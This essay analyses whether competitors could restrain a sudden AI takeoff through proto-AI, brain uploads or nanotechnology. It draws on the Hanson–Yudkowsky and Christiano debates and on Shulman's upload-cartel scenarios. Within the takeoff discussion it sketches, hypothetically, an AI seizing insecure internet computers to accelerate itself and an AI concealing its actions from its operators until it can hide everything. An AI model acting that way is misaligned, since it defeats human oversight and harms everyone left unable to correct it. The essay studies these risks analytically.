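# Whether proto-AI, uploads or nanotechnology would let rivals check a sudden AI takeoff

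## The question and the four conditions for a check on the leader

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last. If it were sudden, one project might emerge able to overrule every government and company on Earth. People who study AI risk have long argued about whether its rivals would already have technology strong enough to prevent this.

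Suppose a company has an AI system that has started to improve itself, and each version is better than the last at designing its successor. Other companies and several governments have useful AI systems too, but none that can improve itself in this way. A few of these outsiders also have working computer emulations of human brains, or factories that build machines atom by atom. Can the outsiders restrain the company, or the AI if the company has lost control of it?

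To *check* a leader here means to use defence, deterrence, bargaining or force to prevent it from imposing its will. This requires less than matching the leader. For example, a country with a few dozen nuclear missiles can check a neighbour that is stronger in every other respect.

### Terms

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* surveys about a dozen ways people use the word "takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from the first roughly human-level system to one vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. He calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and still take only a year or two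 by Bostrom's measure, so two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may expect quite different things.

A *breakout* is the point when one system or project starts to pull ahead of all others. A takeoff can happen without one. In a *local takeoff*, a single project gains most of the new ability, while in a *global takeoff*, the ability grows across a whole economy of traders and competitors.

Three technologies might let rivals check the leader. *Proto-AI* is AI that is useful and fairly general but cannot drive a takeoff by itself. An *upload*, also called a brain emulation or "em", is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Its owner could copy it like any other file and run it as fast as the hardware allowed. *Molecular nanotechnology* means machines that build products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. None of the three existed when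 the argument began, but proto-AI is now in general use.

How suddenly any of these technologies would matter depends partly on *hardware overhang*, which is computing power that already exists when the software able to exploit it arrives. In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary processors ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If somebody found out how to make such chips think well, high-quality thinking might speed up enormously on the day of the discovery, without a new factory or a long build-up that rivals could notice.

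A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. The holder may not use the advantage, but if it does, it could create a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify, so a singleton can also come about by agreement, without a breakout. The opposite is a *multipolar* world, where several actors have comparable power and none can dominate the rest.

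Bostrom also pointed out that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. Any check on the leader therefore has to work before the lead becomes decisive, because after that the leader can keep its rivals behind.

### Where the question comes from

Most of the arguments go back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the subject on Overcoming Bias, their shared blog at the time, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson expected many interdependent actors to advance together, perhaps very fast, because useful innovation comes mostly from a large community whose members trade with and copy one another. Yudkowsky expected one system to outrun the rest, because an AI that rewrites its own design can use each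 improvement to find the next. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

By the end of the following decade, the hopeful side of this had become something like a standard reply. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased the reply, which he had heard several times, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. According to the reply, growth will be continuous and will spread among many projects through trade and theft, so other projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner, and coalitions of them will counterbalance its lead. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing from historical cases that one project could end up dominant even in a gradual takeoff. He later decided that a key step of his argument was flawed and published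 a repaired version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

### The four conditions

The hopeful reply runs several claims together. For rivals to check a leader, all of the following must be true:

1. The technology they would use exists before the breakout.
2. Actors other than the leader have it.
3. Those actors are close enough to the leader in ability when it matters.
4. They can use it in time, and they choose to.

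Any one of these can fail while the other three look fine.

Timing is the simplest case. Late in the debate Hanson remarked that an AI trying to take over a world of ems would find "lots more stronger creatures to beat", which is true if the ems come first. In 2008 he guessed that emulation would take two to six decades, which means it would arrive between 2028 and 2068. If an AI breaks out in 2035, ten years before the first upload would have run, the emulation projects will have no ems to check it with, even if they are rich, alert and spread over a dozen countries.

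UberTool, a company Hanson invented to open the debate, illustrates how the ownership condition can fail. It has a set of tools that improve one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps the important advances to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. If its tools are molecular factories, nanotechnology exists well before the breakout, but only UberTool, the company rivals would need to check, owns any.

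Hanson told this story as a sceptic. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to get better at building them, and invented the mouse in the process. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so secrecy puts a firm at a large disadvantage. He also thought that *leakage*, the spread of a leader's methods to others by publication, hiring, imitation, sale or theft, had spread the gains from farming and industry much more evenly than those from earlier transitions. Engelbart is only one case, though, and he was not trying to take over anything. Not everyone trusts leakage to be enough on its own, either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*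 recommends, among other things, that institutions and policies keep access to frontier AI open to many parties, within and across countries, and that these arrangements be in place beforehand.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook, since from outside it can seem satisfied. Yudkowsky imagined an international race to produce uploads able to do research. Every team has uploads. One team gets a sane and competent set a day before the others, whose uploads still suffer seizures and memory faults. If the available computers can run an upload at ten thousand times human speed, that day is worth about 27 years of work. Here the *lag*, the time a follower needs to reach an ability the leader already has, is one day, and it may be fatal. With computers that run uploads at human speed or below, the same lag would hardly matter. (Yudkowsky did not expect this particular future. He used it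 to show how unstable a race becomes once the racers can improve the thing that does the improving.)

To check the leader, rivals must use their technology in time. In an exchange with Yudkowsky about a two-year takeoff, Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unprecedented. If he is right, rivals with nearly equal AI and a full stock of missiles may not act, because they don't know about the takeoff. A government that does learn of it might still hold back because it fears retaliation or prefers to bargain for a share of the gains.

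### How the conditions fit together

The hardest part of Yudkowsky's picture for Hanson to believe was a takeoff so much shorter than "team lead times and reaction times". These two comparisons correspond to the last two conditions. A rival three months behind misses a one-week takeoff altogether, but trails by an eighth of a two-year takeoff. A government that needs six months to agree on a response is too slow for the one-week takeoff but may be fast enough for the two-year one. So the length of a lag or a political process means little until one compares it with the length of the takeoff.

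Yudkowsky thought that how much sharing would help competitors depended on the shape of technological progress. If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even if nobody shares. If it is steep, a project that keeps its advances private will pull ahead by compound growth and dominate, whereas sharing keeps the group together. If there are cliffs, sharing fails too, because the day after everyone pools their work, one participant can make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over. He thought progress in nanotechnology was steep and progress in AI had cliffs. Hanson objected that any technology looks like a winner-take-all contest if people expect others to treat it as one, and that anyone who says AI is more so than every earlier invention needs a very good additional argument. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI improves through many small steps or a few large ones.

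Since all four conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply. Write E for the technology existing in time, H for others holding it, C for their being close enough, and U for their using it in time:

P(check) = P(E) × P(H given E) × P(C given E and H) × P(U given E, H and C)

As an illustration, if each factor is 80 percent, each step looks fairly safe, but the chance of a check is about 41 percent.

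The factors have to be conditional probabilities, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A longer takeoff, for example, makes a given lag less serious and gives governments more time to act. Estimating each chance separately and multiplying the results will probably give too pessimistic an answer. Having three candidate technologies is also some reason for optimism, because a check needs only one of them to pass all four tests.

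A single means of restraint must meet all four conditions, and the people who have it must be able to use it against the leader. Proto-AI is widespread, and mature nanotechnology would be formidable, but the leader's rivals may not have anything that is both.

### Why a sudden takeoff can still have precursors

An AI breakout can be sudden even if AI short of a breakout is already everywhere, because "sudden" describes how long the change takes, not what the world contains when it begins. For the same reason, a sudden breakout doesn't imply that nobody else had anything comparable beforehand.

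*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a continuous but fast takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where the ground a millimetre away is hardly higher or lower, but one would not want to ski down it. The essay is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Proto-AI would be in use throughout the economy at the start, and the takeoff would be largely done four years later. Yudkowsky's view also had room for a run-up. He told Hanson to expect "some number of years" of work to push an AI to its critical point, and compared the breakout to a pile of uranium, which one can build up gradually until a little more sets off a chain reaction.

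How fast a takeoff is and how local it is are also separate questions. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* warns against reading Hanson as a believer in slow change, since he has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, though he expected that growth to be global. Kokotajlo defended the reverse combination, a fairly gradual takeoff that still leaves one project on top. A forecast of speed alone therefore does not settle whether anyone could check the leader.

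Widespread precursors help with the first two conditions, because the technology then exists and many people have it. But those people may not be close enough to the leader, or may not act.

The first questions are therefore which of proto-AI, uploads and nanotechnology would arrive before a breakout, and who would own them. The next are how far behind the rivals would be, how much less capable that lag would make them, and how fast they could catch up. The last are whether near-equal rivals could stop a leader, and what it would be like to live in a world of many comparable actors.

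## Whether capable AI would be widespread before a breakout

Whether rivals could use proto-AI to check a leader depends on whether their systems are still powerful enough to matter when the leader breaks out, and so on how AI gets from weak to powerful. If it improves in many small steps, many people will own systems nearly as good as the leader's shortly before the breakout, but if it improves in one jump, they may own excellent products that don't help them check the leader.

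### Engelbart and the thousands of small insights

In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reviewing UberTool's business plan. Success would win most of the world economy, so even a tiny chance of it would justify the investment. He asked what would convince them that there was even a tiny chance. He was doubtful because tools often speed up one another's improvement for a while, but such bursts usually run out soon. He counted no more than three in all of history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

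Engelbart, Hanson's real-life example, seemed to have everything the plan required. In 1962 he published a scheme for using computers to extend human intellect, and he knew in some detail what the tools would look like. In 1968 he demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools never made his team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, since Engelbart already had the key insights and lacked the small ones. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single one, to do better.

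Yudkowsky replied under one of Hanson's posts that the difference was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's team could build a better text editor, but its users had the same brains as before, whereas an AI that improves its own design also becomes a better designer. Yudkowsky thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart didn't. Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of this advantage than human teams with tools. Hanson's example is good evidence that a few brilliant ideas don't make a useful product, but weaker evidence about a machine that can do the researchers' thinking for them.

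### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either fizzle or explode. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to about nine hundred more before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, each round is larger than the last until the process meets some limit. A gentle climb would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely. Yet a system with *k* just below 1 can be almost identical to one with *k* just above it. In a follow-up post, he pointed out that a *k* of 1.0006 can be enough to double the neutron output of a sphere of plutonium in a tenth of a second.

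The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the AI's own work drives its progress. While human researchers still do most of the work of improving AI, it can take over a growing share for years, and progress can speed up gradually long before AI could sustain it alone.

Yudkowsky's second argument came from biology. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their brains look much alike, except that the human brain has about four times the volume. Yet four chimpanzees cannot do what one human can, and no number of them would build a nuclear reactor. He argued that general intelligence may therefore have a threshold, where a few last changes turn a mediocre design into an astonishing one. He called this only a light suggestion, because evolution could have made a great many changes in the several million years separating the two species.

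He also described how an AI could run harmlessly in plain view and then take off. In his example, a system runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already identified. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds profitable work and rents a huge amount of computing power. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times as fast, fifty years would shrink to five. Every later improvement would also apply to ten thousand times as many processors. He expected the real explosion once an AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

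All this fits his view that only a few big ideas were missing. In an in-person debate with Hanson in 2011, he estimated that about ten more insights were needed, perhaps only one or two of them important.

The day after *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky listed three trajectories that his analysis permitted:

1. Programmers without much understanding of intelligence build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence works, and then shoots far beyond. This was his main nightmare scenario.
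2. Programmers with partial understanding build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot redesign itself. Researchers push it along fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. It either uses huge amounts of hardware already or gains little from more, so extra computers do not set it off.
3. Programmers with strong understanding build a mind that can modify itself with provable safety, along a planned path. He saw no other way to build an AI that would reliably be friendly to humans.

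He thought a smooth climb led by researchers was less likely, and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Of the three scenarios, it is the only one in which capable AI clearly has time to spread. In the nightmare scenario, the precursor is a fast but rather stupid machine, and in the planned one, a single careful team may have the only working design.

His analysis also implied that a self-improving AI should not climb to the level of a very smart human and then stall, and that researchers should not be able to push an AI smoothly through human genius and somewhat beyond without setting off an explosion. He also ruled out Hanson's forecast as he understood it, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting it. In that forecast, a large and varied population of AIs does the world's work. Each matches or beats people in its field and has common sense there, but none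 is more competent overall than a single human. The AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy speeds up.

If that forecast had been right, proto-AI would have been widespread, with no system able to outpace the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a human skill is like the final product of an economy. An economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers and light bulbs, because all of them depend on the same mines, factories and engineers. He argued that an AI able to replace a human biologist would likewise have to be able to learn many other jobs. He also thought AIs of different designs would struggle to trade what they had learned, which would keep improvements local.

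### Christiano's case for precursors

Hanson's view depended on AI being made of many parts. Christiano defended gradual progress without that assumption in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which he and Yudkowsky later debated online (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He wrote that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. His reasoning was that a slightly worse version of most things is easier to build, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build it first.

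He argued that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, since it would bring in enormous profits for those six months. The same reasoning applies to military force. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, others could have spent less, earlier, on a large but lesser military advantage and used it to take the owner's property. This argument for a check depends on the earlier AI being militarily useful and its owners being willing to attack.

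Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) compares the two positions. World output was then doubling about every 25 years. Christiano expected a four-year doubling, or growth of about 19 percent a year, to come first, while the world was still recognizable. By then everyone would see what was happening, and governments would have some time to prepare. Christiano was less confident in this view than people sometimes suppose, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

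He admitted that the example of chimpanzees is awkward for his view. Alexander calculated that the seven million years between chimpanzee and human, as a share of 500 million years of animal evolution, correspond to about one year of the history of AI since 1955, though he called the comparison very forced. If AI did go from chimpanzee to human level in a year, there would be no four-year doubling first, because an AI at chimpanzee level probably couldn't double anything.

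Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities went unmade until they began to help with survival. Alexander compared this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales leap from almost nothing to millions when it opens one. A company that cares about profit doesn't forget its sales department, and AI companies care very much about making their systems useful.

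Yudkowsky was not persuaded. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could design nuclear plants. So, he argued, there is at least one point in the space of possible minds where a small change in design brings a huge range of new abilities, even though evolution didn't select for them. Alexander concluded that the comparison deserves little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer, is only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff. That seems about right, because the human case shows that such a jump is possible but not how often one would still happen with thousands of engineers searching for every smaller gain on the way.

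Evidence from the history of technology is also mixed. The research group AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found ten events that were large, well-documented jumps. It had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten is too many to use as a base rate. Some of the jumps came from thresholds. Aeroplane speeds had improved steadily for years, but the time needed to travel from Newfoundland to Ireland fell suddenly when an aeroplane first had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping, because that aeroplane was already far faster than the fastest ship.

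### A precursor that does not matter

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky granted that precursors nearly always exist but denied that they have to matter, because a precursor can contain most of the technology and have almost none of the effect. An almost self-sustaining nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first self-sustaining one, at the University of Chicago. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of those was an aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast. In the year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas did a tenth of its business.

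Money and law can widen the gap. The slightly worse AI may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a bigger version, or it may be useful but illegal to use. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose AI could drive a car perfectly, but would end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

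Another of his examples concerned deception. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, which may take only a couple more hours of progress. The operators therefore see no small rebellion before a large one.

Christiano argued that if AI becomes steadily more useful, at some point it will contribute about as much to AI research as humans do. Human researchers were not doubling the quality of AI every ten seconds, so he asked why AI would overtake them only once it could. He expected that at the crossing point AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He also argued that if some system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have happened then.

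This seems to be the best argument either man made in the exchange. It implies that whoever starts first will probably get a slower explosion than if they had waited, which gives everyone else more time to notice. The argument fails, though, if the earlier system is below Yudkowsky's threshold, where self-improvement fizzles out and the system never explodes, however long it runs.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how thoroughly companies search for good ideas. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a leap over earlier Go programs. Christiano attributed this to a large laboratory entering a field previously left mostly to individual programmers. He did not think anyone could make a similar leap in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that important technologies often begin as odd prototypes at the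 edge of a large field. In 1903 the world spent a great deal on transportation, but very little of that money went to the Wright brothers' experiments with flight. Similarly, other companies were spending billions on better software when a team of about fifteen people built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size with comparable computing power was trying to build the same thing. He argued that the AI that breaks out might also come from a neglected area, with a billion dollars invested in it before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

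Christiano and Yudkowsky each described circumstances in which he would move towards the other's view. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started. He would also lean towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI might come out of a gold rush, with dozens of firms making small improvements in the right direction. He still expected the result to be sudden and fatal.

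### How the predictions have done

By December 2026, general-purpose models had become everyday products, and no system had broken out. This is much closer to gradual progress led by researchers than to Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario, which he had thought more likely. Today's models run on enormous amounts of hardware. Humans still direct most of the research that improves them, though AI now writes much of the code. The models have also passed the average human ability that he thought gradual progress could reach, and the best ones outdo most experts at parts of mathematics and programming. He explicitly ruled out models going well past the best humans in every field without an intelligence explosion, and that has not happened yet.

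Yudkowsky was right about specialisation, however, and the forecast he ascribed to Hanson was wrong. The same model drafts contracts, translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, and almost all such models use one basic design, the transformer. The toaster argument has held up well. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to do one demanding human job would be able to learn many. People credit him with predicting more, but he did not write in that passage that such an AI would have a simple design or come from training on an immense quantity of text.

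On hardware, however, Hanson's emphasis on resources has held up better, since AI progress has depended on vast increases in computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind about as formidable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. He admitted that this was a rough guess with no real numbers behind it. Nobody has strictly refuted it, because it concerned what the best possible program could do, but it was a very poor guide to how AI would arrive. The dependence on computing power matters here because a project that needs a warehouse of chips is expensive and hard to hide, and its owners want to sell something along the way to pay for it.

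Hanson misjudged Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing facts about the world into a database by hand. He thought it was promising, while Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon. Today's models were not built from Cyc. But Hanson's broader claim, that an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge, looks reasonable now that companies train their models on a large part of everything humans have written.

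The question of whether AI takes few insights or many is harder to judge. Modern AI can accurately be described as a single good idea, the transformer, made much larger, or as thousands of adjustments to data, chips and training methods, without which that idea would have achieved little. Neither man said in advance how to count insights.

The forecasts from 2021 give clearer results, and Christiano's were often too cautious. He expected Codex, an early AI system for writing programs, to start at less than $10 million a year in value and then double annually. Five doublings would bring that to less than $320 million, but by 2026 coding assistants were earning billions. He also expected the chip designer Nvidia to lose its large profit margins to competitors, but it became the most valuable company in the world. He and Yudkowsky later found something to bet on, which was whether an AI would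 be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance, and Christiano at first gave it 4 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

By those first figures, the result was four times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it should move an undecided person towards Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI can improve at a particular task. It is weaker evidence about a breakout, since two companies achieved it in the same month.

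Christiano's main prediction remains untested. World output has not yet doubled in four years or grown by 10 percent in one. Yudkowsky said 10 percent growth in a year would sound much more like Christiano's future than his own. Both claimed in 2021 that events had favoured them. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had shown reality to be even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. Christiano thought that whatever Yudkowsky's view implied about 2015 to 2020 had been much more wrong than right. People who have since reviewed the 2008 debate's predictions one by one also disagree, mainly because few of the predictions came with a number or a date.

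### Two mistaken inferences

AI has already spread widely without a jump, but that doesn't rule one out. Yudkowsky's position in 2021 allowed for this, since he said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years on, AI was a big deal and still nothing like a mind that could end the world. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of widely used AI before any breakout was 95 percent under the gradual view and 70 percent under the jump view. Someone who started out evenly divided between the two views should now put the gradual view at about 58 percent, which is a small but real change.

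Widespread AI could even make a jump larger by adding to the hardware overhang. Companies have built huge data centres to serve their customers. Whoever discovered a much better method could rent or seize more computing power than Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI could have found in 2008.

Conversely, a leap on one benchmark does not mean that a breakout has begun. AlphaGo leapt ahead at Go without starting to improve itself at everything else. Scores can also leap when the underlying ability is improving steadily. Suppose a task has fifty steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish the task about once in two hundred attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will finish about three times in five. Alexander gave a similar illustration, with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its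 rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the rate of progress is the same.

A leap of that kind may still be dangerous, because the newly possible task might be something like designing a weapon. A gain that carried over to many unrelated tasks would be stronger evidence of a breakout, and the evidence would be stronger still if one project's research began to speed up with each new model while its rivals' did not.

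## Whether uploads would come first and what they would change

A government or company that had fallen behind in AI might still be able to upload its best people and copy them, which would give it minds of human quality without the leader's discoveries about AI. In 2008 Hanson called brain emulation the largest technological disruption that he considered more likely than not to happen. But uploads can check an AI only if they arrive first and many groups own them. If one group got far ahead in uploads, its rivals would need a way to check that group too.

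### What an upload requires

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the steps for emulating a brain in a roadmap that later estimates still build on. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, and image every slice finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses, and identify its cell type. For each type, researchers would need a model that gives the cell's output for any input and any lasting change the input causes. A computer would then run all the models together, wired as in the scan, and connect them to a simulated body. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, reduced this to three requirements: fine enough scans, good enough cell models, and many fast computers.

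Sandberg and Bostrom argued that researchers could upload a brain by learning how each part affects its neighbours, without understanding how the parts together produce intelligence. They could not say how much detail the model would need. Treating each neuron as a simple unit that either fires or doesn't would take about 10^18 operations a second for a human brain. Tracking voltages along each neuron's branches would take 10^22, and adding the chemistry inside the cell would take 10^25. Most experts at the workshop behind their roadmap thought the right level lay within this range, which spans a factor of ten million. If supercomputer trends continued, a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the simplest of these models by 2019 and for the most detailed by 2044. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, those dates would be 2042 and 2087. It is also possible that no level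 is good enough, because the small details a model leaves out always change how the whole brain behaves.

Even a convincing imitation of a person is not an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none, because it reproduces the processes in the brain that wrote the diary.

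### Why the last requirement to arrive matters

In *Total Tech Wars*, a post from the 2008 debate, Hanson pointed out that how sudden the change is depends on the order in which the requirements for uploads arrive. Suppose scans and cell models are ready while an hour of an upload's work still costs $1,000 in computing, and that cost halves every two years. Uploads would undercut a $500-an-hour lawyer after two years and a $30-an-hour clerk after about ten. Everyone would see them coming, and rivals would have years to make their own.

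If the cell model is not found until an hour of computing costs $1, whoever finds it can undercut almost every wage in the rich world that same day and rent a million hours of skilled work for a million dollars. This would be a hardware overhang with uploads in place of AI. Hanson accepted that such a group could gain enormous wealth to use as it saw fit. If it believed it was in a total war, it might turn its discovery into an overwhelming military advantage.

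Scanning could also come last, and rivals would probably notice that more easily. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that uploading would require either nanotechnology or a huge laboratory, and that nobody can hide the laboratory. Rich competitors could see it being built and start building their own.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold emulation back, which suggests it would arrive gradually. They also noted that extra money can fairly easily buy more microscopes and computers, but does much less to improve the understanding of neurons. The cell model is therefore the hardest requirement to speed up, and it is also the one that would cause the most sudden change if it came last.

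### Hanson's upload economy

Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, posted in November 2008, describes how uploads could produce many rich competitors and no ruler. The scenario leaves out other kinds of machine intelligence. When an attempt at uploading costs a trillion dollars and has a 1 percent chance of success, it may be worthwhile for society as a whole, but nobody who controls that much money will believe in it. When the price falls below a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from those failures what to avoid.

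Eventually one project makes an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. It is very expensive to run, but the news attracts enormous investment to the race. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected that competitors could copy the successful approach without starting over. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leader then tries to make its upload cheaper by taking shortcuts in the software, while checking that the upload stays sane. Hanson expected the first few orders of magnitude of cost reduction to come easily. He expected most later gains to come from many small improvements, as they did with Engelbart's tools.

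Some project starts selling uploads once they cost much less than the wages of a profession whose members are willing to be scanned. Selling them may reveal the project's methods, but the revenue is too large to refuse. Customers and regulators need months or years to adjust, which gives competitors more time. The first project to make a working upload may not be the first to sell one. The first seller may not be the first to make uploads very cheap, because that also depends on managers, suppliers and thousands of production details.

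Fast uploads would speed up research and economic growth, and many owners would share in the gains. The winners would become extremely rich, and Hanson thought a leading country might even dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he did not see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over, and he expected self-interest to discourage the rich from wrecking a world they traded with.

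If this is right, uploads would meet the second and third conditions for a check almost automatically, because many groups would have them and those groups would be close together. But this depends on the leader deciding to sell, and Shulman thought the leader would have good reasons not to.

### Shulman's cartel of copies

Replying to Hanson's post, Shulman pointed out that uploads are an easy way to create the kind of cartel Hanson had set aside. If the first project scanned a few experts who share an ideology, the workforce improving its uploads would grow from thousands of human employees to millions of workers who start with identical aims. They could buy up computers in several countries, lobby governments, and keep improving themselves.

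Shulman's follow-up post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, explains why the leading project would keep its uploads to itself. Once an upload engineer costs less than a human one, the project gains more by running another copy than by hiring outsiders or working with competitors. Its progress then depends mainly on how many computers it can get. Shulman expressed this as a growth equation in which a large enough stock of computers makes steady improvement explosive. The project could earn money for computers without revealing its uploads by having fast ones write books, music and games to sell online. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires in secret and prove its success by producing a long, complex text on any subject within moments of a request. Even a firm that cared only about profit would be wrong to sell the uploads themselves, because others would soon copy them and end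 its monopoly.

Shulman doubted that a firm would get to make this choice. Uploads would push wages below what humans can live on and upset the military balance, and he did not believe an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave them in private hands. He thought this less likely than governments knowingly letting private citizens own nuclear missiles. A state could give the project a large share of the country's data centres and scan only people whose loyalty it had checked. Foreign powers could not safely attack in the meantime, because an attack would risk nuclear war, as it would today.

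Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an owner could keep such a workforce loyal. The owner saves a copy of an upload, tests duplicates of it in staged situations while monitoring their software directly, and then makes as many copies of the approved version as needed. After a short period of work, the owner deletes each one and replaces it with a fresh copy of the same saved version, so that none has time to change its mind. This only works if the uploads accept deletion. Shulman thought some people would, either because they regard a copy as a continuation of themselves or because they care more about a cause. A state staffed this way might also be more willing to fight, because if a nuclear exchange destroyed 90 percent of its members, it could replace them as it built new hardware.

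The same method could help rivals check one another. Two states that don't trust each other could set up joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides, to look for forbidden research anywhere in either country. The inspectors would be allowed to send out only short public messages, and the states would regularly reset them to saved versions, erasing their memory of what they had seen, which can't be done with human inspectors. Neither side would then need to fear that the other was using inspections to plan an attack.

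### Factions, profit and fear of war

Hanson did not believe that millions of uploads would stay loyal. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. He expected projects that wanted to make money to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He also thought it would take time to learn how to change human nature very much.

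The comparison with twins is weaker than it seems because twins, unlike uploads, can't be reset to an earlier state. But resetting has a drawback that Hanson could have emphasized more. A copy that loses its memories also loses what it has learned, and research consists largely of learning. The project would have to save new versions of its scientists as they progressed and test each version's loyalty again. So Shulman's method suits guards and inspectors better than the researchers who are supposed to keep the project ahead.

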